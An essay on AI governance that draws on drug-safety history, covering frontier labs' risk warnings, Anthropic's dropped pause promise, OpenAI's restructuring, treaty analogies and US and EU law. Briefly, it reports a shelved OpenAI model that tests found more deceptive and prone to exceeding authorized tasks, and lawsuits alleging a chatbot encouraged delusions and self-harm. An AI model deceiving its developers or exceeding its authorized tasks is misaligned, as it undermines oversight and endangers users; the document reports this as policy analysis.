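Medicines regulators can stop a product before anyone buys it. The United States adopted this approach after a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent in 1937 and killed more than 100 people. No law required the company to test the mixture for safety. Officials could seize the stock only because the label called it an elixir, which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. From 1938, companies had to submit evidence of safety, but a drug could go on sale if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object in time.

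Thalidomide exposed the weakness of that arrangement. A German company sold it from 1957 as a sedative, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. *Regulation Works* recounts that Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the American application at the FDA, worried about signs of nerve damage in adults and wanted to know whether the drug reached the fetus. The manufacturer repeatedly pressed her to approve it, and each time she asked for more data. By late 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected at least 10,000 children in the countries that had allowed it.

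Since Congress changed the law in 1962, a company has needed the FDA's positive approval for a new drug and has had to show in controlled trials that it works. A firm gets no credit for sincerely wanting to help the sick, because every applicant says the same and the reviewer can look at trial results instead. The FDA does consider benefit, and accepts side effects in a cancer drug that it would never accept in a cold remedy, but the company has to measure the benefit rather than promise it. In 1998 the agency approved thalidomide itself for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that doctors and pharmacists follow strict rules to prevent pregnancy.

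This protection also harms patients by delaying good drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the new rules had cut the number of new drugs reaching Americans by more than half, and that patients had lost more from the delay than they gained in safety. Other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. Officials have a reason to be too slow, because patients who die waiting for a good drug are harder to notice than children injured by a bad one.

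Trials also miss harm that takes longer to appear than the trial lasts. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it worldwide in 2004, after a longer trial found that people who had taken it for more than 18 months had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those given a placebo. By then about 20 million Americans had used it.

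## Artificial intelligence built by companies that call it dangerous

The companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) say they want to benefit humanity, but several of their leaders also say their work could cause human extinction. The makers of leaded gasoline and CFCs played down the dangers of their products, whereas AI developers warned of the dangers before most of the harm they fear could happen. If technologies developed with good intentions are hard to restrain mainly because their makers hide the harm or fail to see it, AI should be easier to restrain than leaded gasoline or CFCs.

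### Good aims and public warnings

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its founders said they wanted AI to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Earlier that year Sam Altman, who later became OpenAI's chief executive, had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in 2026, it promoted AI's ability to "improve how humans live", according to CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO* (2026). It also warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

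Some leaders of these companies have estimated the risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". These are personal guesses, since there are no past cases to calculate from.

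In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included three more of Anthropic's founders, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025).

### Why people build what they fear

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that if anyone uses today's methods to build an AI much smarter than people, everyone will die. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they try to explain why people who accept some of this danger keep working on AI. They compare developers with Thomas Midgley, who poisoned himself with the lead he insisted was safe. They admit the comparison is incomplete, because Midgley denied the danger and many AI leaders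 do not.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers keep building partly because they have grown used to the danger. Researchers casually trade estimates of the chance of doom, often 10 percent or higher. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years, so even Amodei's lower estimate is 10,000 times what those engineers would accept. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to optimism, because people who expect to fail rarely start companies. They distrust these founders' risk estimates, just as they would distrust a contractor who had never built a bridge and promised only a 20 percent chance of trouble. They also suspect that many leaders do not fully believe their own warnings. In 2015, such warnings could attract money and respect without anyone having to picture the deaths.

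Much of this is speculation about private motives, as they acknowledge. The bridge comparison is also imperfect, because a town has no bridge if an engineer refuses to build an unsafe one, whereas AI developers expect a rival to build the system if they refuse. But it does show that a good aim has not led these companies to adopt the safety standards of older engineering fields.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, gives a more cynical explanation in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Tobacco companies used to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to future threats, which makes documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and makes AI companies seem like the only ones able to control the technology. He points out that Elon Musk and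 other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them observed it. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning and then praised the American companies' voluntary rules.

The criticism about the moratorium is fair against the executives who signed, but the rest of the theory fits the dates less well. Altman gave his warning before OpenAI existed or had a product to protect. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, added duties for the most powerful models to the Commission's 2021 proposal, so the alarm of 2023 did not spare these companies from regulation. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that executives agreed on the strategy in secret. A warning can also be sincere and still help a company's business, so it is more useful to look at what the companies have done.

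### The argument for careful developers

Anthropic defends its work by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, so careful developers should be at the frontier too. It calls its approach a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

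Some evidence suggests that competitors follow a good example. Anthropic published the first version of this policy in September 2023, with rules for testing its models and protecting them from misuse. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have followed, and note that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on these policies.

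Whether a careful company reduces the danger by joining the race depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent if a careless company leads and 15 percent if a careful one does. A careful company that enters with an even chance of leading cuts the overall risk from 25 to 20 percent. But its money and talent also push its rivals to go faster. If the extra competition adds six percentage points whoever leads, the risk rises to 26 percent, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. A developer has a financial reason to choose estimates that favour carrying on, and can do so sincerely.

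Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused his former colleagues of this kind of reasoning. "They believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves," he said, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. PBS (2026) reported that Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, said both companies were more focused on beating their rivals than on safety.

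The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized a broader attack, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI after warning that such AI could "concentrate power and escape human control", and calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed up AI. Their views are so different that they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

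In *'Not a safe AI company'*, Constantin (2026) reports that the organizers accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropping its promise to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. The company's record on lobbying is mixed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Amodei, unlike the rest of the industry, has called for mandatory government vetting of advanced systems before release. But in October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that month that under the bill the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evidence of such a risk would be hard to gather before a catastrophe.

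Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, rejects the case for joining these companies. In an October 2026 essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he urged worried employees to quit. He had given one reason in an earlier talk in Copenhagen, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*. Even when people with goodwill lead the companies, he said, "it's a question of survival", and only democratic rules that bind every company can solve the problem. If employees follow his advice, the companies may lose the people most likely to object to an unsafe release, though this matters less if those people rarely win such arguments.

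Many employees of AI companies agree with Bengio about common rules. By late July 2026, 1,134 of them had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls for an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI. Nearly half worked at Anthropic, and the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Signing placed little burden on their companies, since it did not yet require anyone to slow down.

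### OpenAI's mission in court

OpenAI's founders wrote their good aim into the purpose of a nonprofit, and the law does not let directors simply abandon that purpose. In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days.

In October 2025 the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as shareholders. The change removed the cap on returns. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change after obtaining several conditions. One requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding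 questions of safety and security. This condition gives the stated purpose some legal force, although the directors themselves judge what the mission requires.

Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and given it $38 million, sued in 2024. He argued that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned its charitable mission and enriched themselves. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims.

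Musk had three years to sue under the law, but he filed four years after his last contribution, as Fortune (2026) explains. He said he would appeal because the jury had never ruled on the merits, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late* (2026). The outcome therefore does not show whether OpenAI kept to its mission, but it does show that a donor will find it hard to enforce a charitable purpose when an organization changes gradually. Musk was also a poor guardian of the mission because he owned a competing AI company.

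### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy required stronger safeguards if a model became capable enough to, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. The company promised to stop developing and releasing such models if it could not build those safeguards in time. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) explains that the conditions were harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models appeared before such studies could finish. Governments had also moved slowly, and no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone, such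 as security against the best-equipped national spy agencies. According to Semafor, one executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Under the new policy, Anthropic keeps its existing protections whatever its rivals do, and publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It will still delay a model powerful enough to do the work of top research teams if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all its competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither promise applies in a close race against rivals that lack strong safeguards, which is when a pause would hurt the company most.

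Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research group GovAI, point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because from its second version the policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent ones. They think being honest about this is better than keeping a promise the company would not follow. But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse. They add that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

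Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its list of versions. Its stated purpose was the same in 2026 as in 2023, but the expected cost of keeping the promise had changed. DuPont had likewise dropped its research on CFC substitutes when it stopped expecting regulation.

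### A shelved model and military contracts

OpenAI is a better example of corporate restraint. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether an AI does what its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

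No law required OpenAI to hold the model back, and doing so delayed a product in a close race. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision to withhold the model fits the idea that a developer with good aims has a reason to stop that a cynical one lacks. But businesses avoid buying software that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to shelve the model even if nobody there cared about catastrophe. A harder test of intent would be a model that was profitable and safe for customers but dangerous to everyone else.

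The companies' limits on military work were less durable. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once prohibited military uses of their models, but between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed course and sought defence partnerships, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). An aim as broad as benefiting humanity rules out very little. It does not conflict with military work, for example, because the companies can describe that work as protecting democracies.

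### Why the nuclear comparison only partly fits

Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have both suggested that the world needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Critics answer that AI has too many uses for that model to work. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that inspectors can separate peaceful nuclear work from weapons work because a power station does not need bomb-grade uranium. Peaceful and dangerous uses of AI are harder to separate, because a system that helps chemists design medicines could also help a terrorist design a nerve agent, and the terrorist might ask it similar questions.

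The line between peaceful and military nuclear technology was less clear than comparisons with AI suggest, as India's 1974 test showed. The contrast still holds, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty could ban nuclear explosives outright with little harm to industry. A ban on general-purpose AI would also remove its medical uses and office software, and the people who use them would object.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, which exporters can withhold. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, which governments can also restrict because one Taiwanese company dominates their production and depends on machines from one Dutch company. Smugglers have nevertheless taken large numbers of restricted chips to China, and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer.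 Once someone publishes a finished model, anybody can copy it. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public models from closed developers.

The two technologies also give countries different kinds of advantage. Having even one old bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas the advantage from an AI model depends on how it compares with newer ones. A government that falls slightly behind in AI loses some advantage every month, which makes a pause harder to accept. AI Frontiers allows that superintelligence might be an exception, if it gave its creator a permanent lead.

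Nuclear history can still be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it and finds that many use it as a warning or a source of ideas, which does not require the technologies to be alike. One lesson from the failed Baruch Plan is that a rival will reject controls that lock in another country's lead.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose something close to the international authority of 1946. Only one laboratory, run by many countries, would be allowed to build advanced AI, and those countries would share the benefits. Everyone else could build narrow systems for particular jobs. Governments would ban training above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ computing operations. That is a tenth of the level at which the European Union now presumes that a model needs special safety rules,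 so the ban would cover many models already on sale. The paper does not discuss whether governments would agree to the proposal.

*Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a *Financial Times* column in the *Irish Times*, argues for an AI disarmament treaty between the United States and China, but says regulation will probably fail. After meeting President Xi in November 2026, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that he gave no details.

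### Whether the Montreal Protocol is a better model

The Montreal Protocol restrained a useful commercial product, so it might seem a closer match for AI than a weapons treaty. Some AI proposals use similar methods. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, would have countries regulate the strongest AI at home, share its benefits widely, and restrict supplies to countries that don't join. O'Keefe modelled it on Atoms for Peace, but the sharing and the restrictions also resemble the Protocol's fund and trade ban.

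In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that countries refuse imports from places without approved AI rules, including goods whose makers had used AI. The Montreal Protocol's members considered a similar ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that it was not feasible. Customs officers who can test a refrigerator for CFCs have no such test for whether an AI designed a shirt.

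The conditions that helped governments agree on CFCs are mostly missing for AI.

| Condition | CFCs in the 1970s and 1980s | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | Five American companies and a limited number abroad | A few leaders, with others months behind |
| What buyers want | Cold food or working spray, from any gas | The capability itself |
| Substitute | Available for spray cans, and within reach for refrigerators | Narrow systems for some jobs |
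| Evidence of the main harm | Chlorine and ozone that scientists could measure | Forecasts that experts dispute |
| Detecting cheats | Air samples | Data centres and chip sales, but no direct test |

The row on what buyers want is probably the most important. An AI that can plan, write software and do research is valuable for the same abilities that make it dangerous, so in this respect it is more like DDT than a refrigerant.

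The nearest equivalent to the spray-can ban might be a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful ones with little human help. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters demanded such a ban outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Customers could keep every product they already had, but developers would resist the ban far more than deodorant makers did theirs, because they expect self-improvement to decide who wins.

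The Protocol's rules for updating limits as the science changes would still be useful, since AI changes faster than treaties do. Its trade ban and fund could also bring in hesitant countries once the United States and China had agreed, but they would not give those two governments a reason to agree.

### How Europe and California treat a developer's purpose

The European Union's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mostly by its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider gives in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Software sold to rank job applicants has to meet strict requirements, but the same software sold to sort recipes does not. A customer who uses the recipe tool to choose employees takes on the provider's duties. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 to delay most of the high-risk requirements until December 2027 or later.

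Good intentions are not a defence against the prohibitions in the EU's AI Act. The Act bans certain manipulative techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour and harming them, so a company can break the rule without meaning to. But the Act does not cover systems used exclusively for defence or national security, so a government's purpose can exempt a system that would be prohibited in commercial use.

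A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so the EU's AI Act regulates the strongest ones by what they can do. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Whatever its reasons for building the model, the developer must then test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

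California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also sets its threshold by computing power, at 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. This makes a company's own promises legally binding, but the company can change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic meets these duties through a separate document, so dropping its pause promise did not by itself break the law.

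A company's state of mind matters in one provision of SB 53, which forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Robert Kehoe might have claimed good faith for much of what he said about lead, but he would have had trouble showing that Midgley's assurances, made without data, were reasonable.

Computing thresholds are easy to check and do not depend on developers' sincerity. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that these thresholds become less effective as developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A threshold that catches the most dangerous models one year may miss equally dangerous ones the next.

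The lag between warning and regulation for AI depends heavily on which warning is counted. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might lose control of machines that learn, 65 years before the European duties for powerful models began. Counting from the extinction statement of May 2023, the lag was about two years. The later date is a better comparison with lead or CFCs, because Wiener was warning about machines that nobody could yet build. The European duties still let developers continue as long as they manage the risk.

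### The federal government's orders and the states' lawsuits

In June 2026 a presidential order called for a voluntary framework that would give the American government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

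Anthropic's reputation for caution did not protect it from this intervention. The episode also shows how quickly a government can act against an AI company, whereas lead's makers fought their limits in court for over two years. But the withdrawal lasted only 19 days, and because officials used export controls instead of a published safety standard, other developers could learn little from it about what they had to do. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

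The White House then returned to voluntary promises. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Outside audits could give the public better evidence than the companies' own reports. But the accord is not binding, so a company that found compliance too expensive could rewrite its promise, as Anthropic did.

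State attorneys general have relied on ordinary law instead. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported that month. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

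As in the cases against Meta, the company's reassurances may count against it. Public warnings create a different legal problem, because a manufacturer that has predicted catastrophe will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen serious harm. But a general warning about extinction would not prove that the company knew of the particular fault that injured a child.

These suits concern harm to individual users, which courts know how to compensate. The threat of damages gives companies too little reason to prevent the catastrophes that Amodei and Altman describe, because no court could compensate the victims.

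### Preparing for harm whatever the makers intend

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for paying more attention to the institutions that have to cope with AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they expect people and organizations to change more slowly, and they expect that slower pace to determine how soon AI affects society. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs, and its performance on open-ended ones.

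They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence. Resilience is the ability to absorb an attack or accident and recover. A hospital can keep paper procedures for when its computers fail, software makers can fix flaws faster, and companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are buying. These measures work against both a criminal using a downloaded Chinese model and a mistake by a well-meaning American company, so nobody has to decide which developers to trust.

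Resilience helps less against the outcome Yudkowsky and Soares fear, because a society cannot recover if nobody survives. It also moves some of the cost from AI companies to hospitals, schools and taxpayers. Parents did not have to filter leaded exhaust out of the air at home to protect their children, and few people would have thought that a fair alternative to removing lead from gasoline.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. If they are right about the pace of change, governments have years to prepare. But hospitals and government agencies change just as slowly, and many have barely started preparing.
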